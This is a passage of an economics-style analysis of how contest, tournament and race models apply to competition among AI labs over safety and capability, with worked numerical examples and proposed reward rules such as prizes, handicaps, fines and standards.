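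The larger drop can occur even when luck plays some part in the outcome. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, cites a result by Alcalde and Dahm for a version of the Tullock contest in which each contestant's chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power. When that power is 2 or more, the contest has an equilibrium with the same average efforts as the all-pay auction. A ranking that responds sharply to effort can therefore discourage a laggard as much as a perfectly accurate one.

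Whether the leader slackens depends on how the gap arose. In *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, Nti (1999) found that when the favourite in a Tullock contest values the prize more, it works harder and the underdog works less. When the underdog's value rises, both work harder. In an all-pay auction, a rise in the favourite's value leaves its own average effort unchanged and lowers the underdog's. So a leading lab will slacken if its rival comes to care less about a safety reward, but it need not if the gap grows because the leader comes to care more.

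With more than two labs, some may drop out. If four labs value the prize at 1, Corchón's condition for taking part in a Tullock contest implies that a fifth will make no effort unless it values the prize at more than 0.75. With only two such rivals, the threshold is 0.5. In the all-pay auction, a lab that values the prize even slightly less than two or more equal leaders never competes. Baye and colleagues showed that if there is one leader and several equal laggards, there are many equilibria, which differ in how many laggards compete. Total effort is highest when only one laggard competes.

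These results assume that contestants know exactly how much their rivals value the prize. Kirkegaard dropped this assumption and reversed one of the conclusions. In his all-pay auction, each contestant privately draws its value at random from a range, and one contestant's range extends higher than the other's. If the two start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both put in more effort on average, since the weaker contestant may still value the prize more. But a large gap still discourages the weaker contestant, whose average effort falls to zero as the other's range grows without limit.

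Kirkegaard's assumption is more realistic for labs, which can only guess at each other's costs and priorities. Under it, a small gap might do no harm, but a large and obvious one still would. Experimenters have tested the discouragement effect on people in all three kinds of contest, and much of their work supports it, according to Sheremeta's IZA World of Labor overview.

### Races in which rivals see each other's progress

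In the models so far, labs choose their effort once, before they know how the contest is going. In a race, a firm can find out that it has fallen behind and react. Economists built the classic race models for patents, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. These models therefore describe the capability race better than a contest for safety, and they leave out any choice between safety and speed.

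Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that even a tiny lead can make a rival quit. In their first model, two firms do research at a fixed pace. The longer a firm has spent on research, the higher its chance of making the discovery at any moment, and each firm knows how long the other has spent. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both started from scratch and kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

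Suppose firm 1 starts slightly earlier. If both firms keep going, firm 1 will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. From then on firm 1 will not quit, so firm 2, which still expects a loss, has to. Firm 2 can work this out at the beginning, so it never starts. The authors call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Firm 2 stays out even though it could have been lucky and made the discovery first, because it has no way to overtake firm 1 in experience.

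In the second model, the follower can overtake the leader. The research has two stages, and everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first. A firm with less experience may complete that stage first by luck, and its rival may then quit instead. Depending on the costs and chances, the follower may drop out at the start, stay in until a certain date, or stay in unless the leader completes the first stage early enough.

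In the third model, the follower can catch up in secret. In each period, a firm can stand still, move one step or move two steps, and moving two steps in one period costs more than moving one step in each of two periods. Each firm sees where its rival was at the end of the last period, but not what it is doing now. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind sometimes moves two steps, hoping that the leader has moved only one.

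For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 0.4 and a double step costs 1. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The authors' conditions imply that the follower quits with probability 0.88 and takes a double step with probability 0.12. The leader takes a double step with probability 0.8, although it needs only one step, because if both firms cross the line together, the one that goes further past it wins.

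Fudenberg and colleagues found that the faster firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead that makes a follower quit. If they can observe each other instantly, any lead is enough. They also found that a larger prize makes firms that are level or nearly level compete over more of the race, but has no effect when the gap is two steps or more. In this model, a sponsor cannot get a distant laggard to compete again by offering more money for first place.

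Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck in which two players move towards a finishing line and see every move the other makes. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival can affect it only in the first stage. Who gives up depends on the distance each player has left to run, how much it values the prize, how efficiently it makes progress and how patient it is. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, described the lack of uncertainty as the least satisfactory feature of this work.

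A laggard gives up less abruptly when progress depends partly on chance. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), which models such a race, both players still know the gap between them. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Vickers analysed a similar tug-of-war, which ends when one player gets a set number of stages ahead. Once someone takes the lead, both players' efforts fall markedly, but neither stops until the contest is over. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), two firms run a two-stage race and know who is ahead. The leader again does more research than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up.

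Labs, however, have no single finishing line. They earn money from each generation of models, and the next generation gives a laggard another chance. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) models this kind of continuing rivalry. Two firms sell competing products, each firm's profit depends on how its technology compares with the other's, and both know the size of the gap. A laggard has to match the leader's technology before it can move ahead.

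If customers can easily switch between two firms with equally good technology, neither firm earns much. Each has a strong reason to innovate, because a lead would let it escape the competition. A laggard has a weaker reason, since catching up would only bring it into the same low-profit competition. Stronger competition therefore makes evenly matched firms innovate more and laggards innovate less. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) used a simpler version of the model to explain data on British companies. Innovation, measured by patents, first rose with competition and then fell.

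Vickers had reached a related conclusion about a series of patent races. Intense competition in the product market can help one firm pull further and further ahead, while milder competition can lead firms to keep overtaking each other. In these models, strong rivalry may give good results at first but later leave one firm far behind.

The capability race probably most resembles a race between nearly level firms, at least among the US labs if Amodei is right about how close they are. Each lab sees its rivals' progress late and incompletely, mostly when they release a model, and a lab in second place can still earn a lot of money. A small lead is therefore unlikely to drive a rival out, although it does in the first of Fudenberg and colleagues' models. Even in that model, neither firm would quit if both could expect a profit by staying to the end.

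Safety effort is even harder for rivals to observe. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, firms keep their progress secret, and one drawback is that they duplicate each other's work, mostly early in the race. But secrecy also helps a sponsor of safety, because a lab cannot give up over a lead it does not know about. A detailed public ranking would show each lab where it stands, which might spur on those just behind the leader and discourage those far behind.

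### Why a laggard may gamble instead of quitting

Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers could not choose how much luck affected their results, but labs often can. A lab might improve a familiar method by a fairly predictable amount, or bet on an untested one that could turn out much better or much worse.

In the two-lab tournament with a gap of 2, the laggard wins 8% of the time. If it triples the standard deviation of its own noise without changing its expected score, it wins 26% of the time. Even if the added noise also lowered its expected score by 2 points, it would win 10% of the time, which is still better than 8%. The leader prefers less noise, because more would raise its chance of losing.

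A fixed standard also tempts a lab to gamble if it expects to fail. If the standard is midway between the two labs' expected scores, the laggard passes 16% of the time, and the same gamble would raise this to 37%. It would cut the leader's chance from 84% to 63%. A tournament tempts a lab to gamble whenever it is well behind its rival, but a fixed standard does so only if the lab's expected score is below the standard. A regulator can therefore remove the temptation by setting a standard that the lab expects to meet, although the lab would then have less reason to improve once it was comfortably above the standard.

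*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) includes the choice to make a risky move in a race. The title refers to a long pass that a losing American football team may throw near the end of a game, which will probably fail but could win it. A follower that is not too far behind stays in the race because it hopes to catch up with such a move. As the move's outcome becomes less variable, the result approaches ε-preemption, and a slight lead is again enough to make the follower quit. Gambling can also restore effort in the tournament. At a gap of 3, the laggard's gamble raises the marginal incentive for both labs from 0.03 to 0.08 because it makes near-ties more common.

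A gamble's effect on safety depends on where the lab makes it. In the capability race, a laggard might release a model after fewer tests, or scale up a design whose behaviour nobody understands well. The lab gets the capability prize if this works, but the public bears most of the loss if it goes badly wrong. A lab that quits the race would be safer than one that stays in by gambling like this.

In a contest for safety, a laggard might instead take a risk on a new way of controlling its models. This could be good for everyone if the lab tries the method in research, where a failure does little harm, and other labs can copy it when it works. It is much more dangerous if the lab relies on the method in a model it already sells.

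Average safety then predicts harm poorly. Suppose the luck in a lab's score reflects its models' actual safety, and each point of lost safety doubles the expected damage. If the lab triples the standard deviation without changing the average, expected damage rises almost sevenfold, because the bad outcomes add far more damage than the good ones prevent.

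## Models of AI labs that trade safety against speed

Several economists and AI researchers have modelled the capability race as a tournament in which safety effort slows labs down. Labs may therefore win by making less safety effort, whereas they win the contests described so far by making more. A strong incentive to win, which helps in a contest for safety, does harm in this race.

### Why a large lead can make the race safer

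The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each lab starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other lab gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a lab minds losing to a rival. If there is a disaster, every lab gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity might be low if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would threaten the wider economy that all firms depend on.

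Suppose two labs know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. A win would therefore be worth less than s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard has no reason to undercut as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which means that s can be at most Δ/e. The leader goes up to that limit:

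winner's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With an enmity of 0.5, the winner can reach a safety level of only 0.2 if its lead is 0.1, but can be completely safe if its lead is 0.5. If the labs are level, the winner takes no safety precautions.

Under the same formula, adding labs increases the risk of disaster. Suppose each lab's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a lab gets nothing if a rival wins. The average risk is then 67% with two labs and 83% with five, because the top two labs are usually closer in capability when there are more labs. If capability ranges from 0 to 4, leads are larger relative to the speed a lab gives up for safety, and the average risk with two labs falls to 23%.

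A gap between labs makes close results rarer in both contests, so a lab's choice is less likely to decide who wins. In a contest for safety, labs respond by taking less care, whereas the leader in the capability race takes more because it can win without skimping on safety.

Luck makes this less clear-cut. Suppose the race has random noise, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, and a lab gets nothing if its rival wins. A lab's payoff is then its chance of winning times its safety. A little more safety makes each win more valuable but costs the lab some close races, so it stops where

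safety = chance of winning ÷ g(lead)

As before, g is the density of the noise difference. The lead is the capability gap that remains after accounting for what each lab gives up for safety. The table uses normal noise, and the noise difference between the labs has a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance that the winner causes a disaster |
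|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 63% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 73% | 27% |

The leader takes more care as the gap grows, but the laggard takes less, because it seldom wins and so has little to lose by making its rare wins more dangerous. Total risk still falls because only the winner's safety counts. If both labs released their models without changing their safety choices, the chance that at least one caused a disaster would fall only from 75% in the top row to 71% in the bottom row. So the claim that a large gap makes the race safer depends on the loser's AI never being used, or at least never being dangerous.

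### How decisive a small lead is, and what rivals know

When the labs are equal, the last formula becomes 1 ÷ (2 × g(0)). The same g(0) determines effort in a tournament for safety between equal labs, where less noise makes both labs work harder on safety. In this model, halving the noise instead halves their safety, from 0.50 to 0.25, because a small advantage in speed is more likely to decide the race.

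Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study the trade-off between safety and performance in *Information Hazards in AI Races*. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. They also find that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they can relax if the gap is large but compete harder if it is small.

Armstrong and colleagues' noise-free model shows how these effects can balance. In one case, two labs have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither benefits if the other wins. If neither lab knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the risk is below 50% only when the gap between them exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average risk rises to 67%.

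Public information about capability could therefore do harm when the leading labs are nearly level, as Amodei says the US labs are. But if public information about safety shows a lab that its rival is careful, the lab has less need to skimp on safety itself.

### More labs, and a danger that may not deter them

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share the same pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

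The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In UChicago Harris's account of the research, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, whoever builds it. If catastrophe is avoided, the winner gains 10 and the loser gains nothing. If it happens, each firm loses 20. The winner's expected payoff is then −5 and the loser's is −10. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the winner. If each firm instead lost 200 in a catastrophe, both expected payoffs would be far worse, but the difference between them would still be 5.

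*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the timing of deployment. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size deters nobody. This holds only if a lab's own choice does not change the risk. If rushing increases the risk, a larger potential loss gives the lab a reason to slow down.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at a critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can invest more in both safety and speed. A government that limits every lab's computing power might therefore raise the risk in a small market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a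 cautious public project can help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

### When a rival's release is a free test

Competition can also make firms release a product too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and decide in the next period whether to release it. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases first and whose product turns out to be safe keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

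Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm serving the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 5 from an unsafe one. Releasing now therefore brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the firms would do best together by waiting. But releasing first also brings a gain in the next period:

gain from being first = chance that both products are safe × (early firm's market share − ½)

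If the two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5, both products are safe 72% of the time. If the early firm gets 80% of the market, the gain is 0.22, which exceeds the expected loss, so each firm releases now whatever it expects the other to do. At 60%, the gain is only 0.07 and both wait. At 70%, the gain is 0.14 and the result depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. If both release, they split the market and each expects to lose only 0.1 in the first period, so a firm that expects its rival to release will release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

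Similar technology makes a race more likely. If the two products' risks were independent, both would be safe only 64% of the time. Even with an 80% share, the gain would then be 0.19, too small to make releasing now the best choice whatever the rival does.

Firms free-ride when private tests are less reliable and both products have the same hidden faults, because each firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release. Suppose the chance of a fault is 24%, tests catch three-quarters of faults, and the early firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that goes first alone can expect a profit of 0.02, while its waiting rival can expect 0.30. If neither goes first, each can expect 0.12. Both therefore wait, although their combined profit would be higher if one went first.

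This kind of delay may be good for safety. Choi and colleagues measure it against the firms' joint profit. They find that it is usually best for both firms to wait when the harm to society is large. To encourage this, they suggest setting liability so that the firms' joint interests match society's, then reducing the advantage of being first and making the technologies less alike. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct risk-based regulation, as in the EU's AI Act, may be justified. Such a rule is a fixed standard that removes the worry that a rival will release early, provided the rival must also meet it.

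### Whether labs stop when they can see each other stop

The models above let labs choose once or twice. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, and it ends when both have stopped. After stopping, a firm still earns money from the technology it has, but it earns less if its rival continues.

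If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race always ends in time to limit the danger. The firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, but they stop by the point where taking one more step while the rival stands still would raise a firm's profits by no more than it raises the risk of losing them. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

How far the firms go depends on how much more they profit from being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.0 units of progress if the firms always split the market evenly, and 3.5 if a firm with better technology gets a moderately larger share.

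A firm has less reason to stop first if its rival takes time to notice. Until the rival notices, it gains ground and the risk continues, so each firm would prefer to stop second. In an example with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 10% per period, neither firm has a reason to stop first if the average delay is longer than 15 periods, so it is an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop. When it is short enough, they overshoot the earlier limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

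Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever agree to stop. In the same example, firms that are willing to stop can do so together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 periods, because waiting for proof of the other's good faith would take too long. With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm would rather wait for proof, so both race until disaster. Below 0.6, the news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

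*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows a lab to restart research after a pause, which *Racing to Ruin* rules out. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading lab's capability exceeds that knowledge. Two labs that start with equal capability can either race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With one set of parameter values, pacing becomes possible when the hazard of racing reaches 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing. The result differs from the cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared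 Catastrophic Risk* because here the leading firm's own speed determines the danger.

Labs can sustain pacing through a competitor-contingent pledge, under which each lab paces only while the other does and races forever if the other breaks the agreement. When one lab is ahead and close enough to the safe level, it waits for the other to catch up. The laggard works at full speed instead of giving up, because the leader's restraint makes catching up possible.

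Secret progress weakens the pledge. Labs often use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breach only when the new model comes out. With the same values, the formula implies that pacing can survive a detection lag of up to 0.61 periods at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6. The pledge is therefore most fragile when the hazard is moderate, and rules requiring labs to disclose their internal models would help most in that case.

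### An estimate of how much competition adds to the risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much faster labs race than they would under a common rule. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

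In the model, the risk of catastrophe rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower lab has more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

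Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the total over the whole period) before labs accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing lab needs 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the better chance of winning that the delay would give its rivals. Another 0.005 comes from the hazard externality, because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds and the other two labs bear the rest.

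| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

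There is no single correct figure for the contest's share of the extra risk, because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects. The share depends on which of the two Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

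These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any real lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the contest accounts for whatever speed the other forces do not.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69% when Gan removes the contest first, and to 44% on average. If the probability is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but he argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

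Gan also tested what happens if every lab has to devote more of its computing power to safety. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also coordinated their speed, it would be 4.1%. Without coordination, they respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75% and leaving no computing power for customers. The model probably overstates this response, because its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. A real lab would lose revenue if it stopped serving them.

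The common rule lowers risk so much largely because it delays takeoff by more than four years. If a government could delay takeoff by only a year, the best common rule would leave the risk at 47%, not far below the 53.6% from a high safety share. Limiting speed therefore has a large advantage only if labs and governments would keep the limit for years.

Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated speed, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

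### How large a safety reward would have to be

A tournament or a fixed standard for safety would have to compete with the capability prize. The two-lab race with noise shows by how much. Suppose a sponsor adds a safety reward with a marginal incentive of m, and the capability prize is V. Equal labs then choose

safety = (½ + m/V) ÷ g(0)

With g(0) equal to 1, a marginal incentive worth 1% of the capability prize raises safety from 0.50 to 0.51, and one worth 10% raises it to 0.60. The reward rule affects safety only through this marginal incentive, m. If a sponsor doubles a 1% incentive by switching from a poorly designed tournament to a well-placed threshold, safety rises by another 0.01. When the safety reward is this small, the choice between a tournament and a threshold hardly affects the risk.

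In Gan's model, a sponsor that wants to pay for delay faces a similar problem. At the coordinated speed, a lab gains about 2.7% of its expected payoff by arriving one month earlier, even after counting its own share of the extra hazard. A lab with an expected payoff of $500 billion would need about $13 billion to accept a one-month delay. No medal or research prize comes close to that amount, but losing access to a large market might, because it would take away part of the capability prize.

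Even a small reward can be enough to motivate safety work that hardly slows a lab down, such as publishing a finished safety technique. These models leave out such work because they assume that all safety work slows development. They are therefore a better guide to decisions such as delaying a release or diverting computing power than to safety effort in general.

### One lab's restraint compared with a standard for all

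Unlike a reward to a single lab, a standard that binds every lab lets equal labs all take the same extra care without any of them becoming less likely to win. In the two-lab race with noise, a standard that requires complete safety doubles each lab's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.50, because each lab wins as often as before and its wins no longer end in disaster.

One lab's restraint can also help if others believe in it. Suppose one lab commits to complete safety. Its rival can then win while taking more care, and raises its own safety from 0.50 to 0.80. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 14%. Even the committed lab does better than before, with an expected payoff of 0.30. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment, and that everyone may gain. But once its rival has become more careful, the first lab could raise its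 payoff to 0.42 by breaking its promise, so the commitment works only if the lab cannot quietly abandon it.

Gan is less hopeful about one lab acting alone. If one of the three labs in his model slows to the coordinated speed, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. One lab's restraint reduces the risk less in this model because every lab's research adds danger, even if that lab loses the race. Gan also expects that the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

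A lab that trails in capability may support a strict common safety standard if it is close behind the leader but resist it if it is far behind. In the noisy race, if the capability gap is 0.8, requiring complete safety from both labs cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 2%, because it can no longer make up lost ground by taking risks. Its expected payoff falls from 0.09 to 0.02, which gives it a strong reason to oppose or evade the standard. With a gap of 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 37% to 16%, but its expected payoff rises slightly because its wins are now safe.

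### Results that depend on the form of the contest

The effect of adding labs depends on how much resource and danger each new lab is assumed to add. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. In his main version, each lab's share of the total danger shrinks as labs join, and four labs race at the highest possible speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in his examples with one to five labs.

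How rivals respond to restraint depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, the winner gets the prize on top of a payoff that every lab receives if there is no catastrophe. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that payoff, and speed up if it is less. His main example lies exactly on the boundary, where small changes have no effect. The direction could easily differ for real labs, and nobody has measured it.

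Gan's contest also depends only on the difference between arrival dates, so a common rule that delays all labs by a year leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. The labs lose little by coordinating, since the prize is still there when they arrive. If a lab outside the agreement could take the prize in the meantime, each month of delay would hurt the members far more. A standard that binds all US labs but not their Chinese rivals would then work more like one lab slowing down alone than like Gan's common rule.

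## Reward rules designed to keep laggards trying

A sponsor that wants labs to compete on safety can add prizes for labs other than the winner, adjust scores, split the field or pay for progress. Each of these changes moves some of the marginal incentive towards the labs that are behind.

Suppose two of four labs are tied for the lead and the other two are tied 2 points behind. Each lab's noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows each lab's marginal incentive. The sponsor expects to spend 1 under every rule except the fine, which brings in 1.

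| Rule | Each leading lab | Each lagging lab |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool to first place | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Half to each of the first two | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Whole pool to first place, with 2 points added to the laggards' scores | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Half to the winner of each of two divisions | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Half to each lab that meets a standard midway between the groups | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fine of 1 for last place | 0.04 | 0.29 |

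### More than one prize

If the sponsor splits the prize pool between first and second place, the laggards' incentive almost doubles, because a laggard no longer has to beat both leaders to win a prize. But the leaders' incentive falls by almost three-quarters, since both will probably finish in the top two anyway.

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, worked out when a sponsor should offer several prizes instead of one. In their model the highest effort always wins, and contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. If each unit of effort costs no more than the one before, a single first prize produces the most total effort, whatever the distribution of abilities. If each unit costs more, several prizes may be better.

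A second prize makes the ablest contestants work less, because they lose less by missing first place. It makes weak contestants work harder, because second place is the best most of them can hope for. The case for a second prize is stronger when effort gets much harder the more a contestant does, because weak contestants are doing little and can easily add more.

In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three contestants compete for a pool of 1. Effort costs its square times a number between 0.5 for the ablest contestant and 1 for the weakest, with every value equally likely. The best split is about 0.63 for first place and 0.37 for second. Their formulas imply these efforts:

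| Contestant's cost number | Effort with a single prize | Effort with prizes of 0.63 and 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

A second prize raises average effort by only about 4%, but it almost doubles the weak contestant's effort. This makes it more useful to a regulator that worries about the least careful lab than to one that wants the most effort overall. A lab's first safeguards probably cost less than its last ones, which favours several prizes. Rising costs alone do not show that several prizes are best, though, because the best split also depends on how steeply costs rise and how widely abilities vary.

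A sponsor can also spread prizes over time. *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, by Sela and Tsahi, studies a contest between two players in which the first to win two matches wins overall. If the players are equal, the way the prize money is divided between matches does not change total effort. If they are unequal, the sponsor gets more effort by paying something for the early matches than by saving all the money for the overall winner.

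### Handicaps and separate divisions

A handicap adds points to a weaker contestant's score, which restores the close finishes that make effort worthwhile. In the four-lab example, it raises the laggards' incentive from 0.04 to 0.26 and produces the largest total incentive in the table. However, the laggards then win as often as the leaders despite being 2 points less safe, so a customer who took the prize as a sign of safety would often choose a less safe lab.

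The sponsor also has to know how far apart the labs are. If two labs are 2 points apart and the sponsor adds 4 points to the laggard's score, the leader falls 2 points behind, and both labs' incentives are as weak as they were without a handicap. If the sponsor recalculates the handicap every year, a laggard that makes lasting progress loses a point of handicap for every point it gains.

A handicap does more harm when the reward is permission to sell an AI model. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model by Jagadeesan and colleagues that sets looser safety constraints for newer companies so that they can enter the market, but call this unrealistic in many settings. Looser constraints would also expose the public to more danger from the newcomers' AI models. A sponsor can limit the risk by applying the handicap only to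 a bonus and holding every lab to the same minimum standard. Drugov and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Kirkegaard in which the best contest for unequal players includes such a minimum.

Separate divisions let laggards compete with each other, as boxers do in weight classes. If each division gets half the pool, all four labs have an incentive of 0.14, which is more than three times what the laggards had before and about half what the leaders had. But each division needs at least two labs of similar strength, and there are only about five frontier labs. If only one lab is far behind, it has a division to itself and wins without any effort.

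### A fine for the lab in last place

A fine for coming last gives the labs at the bottom the strongest incentive. In the four-lab example, the incentive is 0.29 for the laggards and 0.04 for the leaders, the reverse of what a prize for first place produces. Equal prizes for every lab except the last have the same effect on effort as a fine of the same size, but the sponsor pays instead of the lab.

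A fine for last place works less well if one lab is far behind the others. With two labs level at the front and a third 2 points behind, a fine of 1 gives the third lab an incentive of 0.16, compared with 0.04 from a prize for first place. If the third lab is 4 points behind, the fine's incentive is only 0.01, because the lab will almost certainly pay it whatever it does. The fine then takes money from the lab that most needs to spend more on safety. Some lab also has to pay the fine even when all the labs are careful.

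### Rewards for improvement and a standard with two steps

A sponsor could instead pay each lab for beating its own past score. A fixed payment per point of improvement gives every lab the same marginal incentive, however far behind it is. But, as with ARI's proposed tax credit, a better result this year makes next year's improvement harder, which economists call the ratchet effect.

A standard can also have two steps, with a bonus for reaching the lower one and a further bonus for reaching the higher one. To compare these rules, suppose one lab is 3 points behind its only rival, and each rule costs the sponsor 1 on average:

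- **Prize for first place.** The winner gets 1, which gives the laggard an incentive of 0.03.
- **Bonus for improvement.** Each lab gets 1 if it improves on last year's score by at least the expected amount. Luck affects both years' scores, so the combined noise has a standard deviation of √2, and the incentive averages 0.28.
- **Two-step standard.** A lab gets 0.5 for reaching the laggard's expected score and another 0.5 for reaching the leader's. The laggard's incentive is 0.20.

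Much safety effort, such as testing each new model, has to be repeated every year. Under the improvement bonus, an extra point from such effort raises the lab's chance of a bonus this year and lowers it by the same amount next year. If the lab values next year's money at 90% of this year's, only a tenth of the incentive remains.

| Rule | Laggard's incentive this year | After counting the effect on next year's reward |
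|---|---|---|
| Prize for first place | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Bonus for improvement | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Two-step standard | 0.20 | 0.20 |

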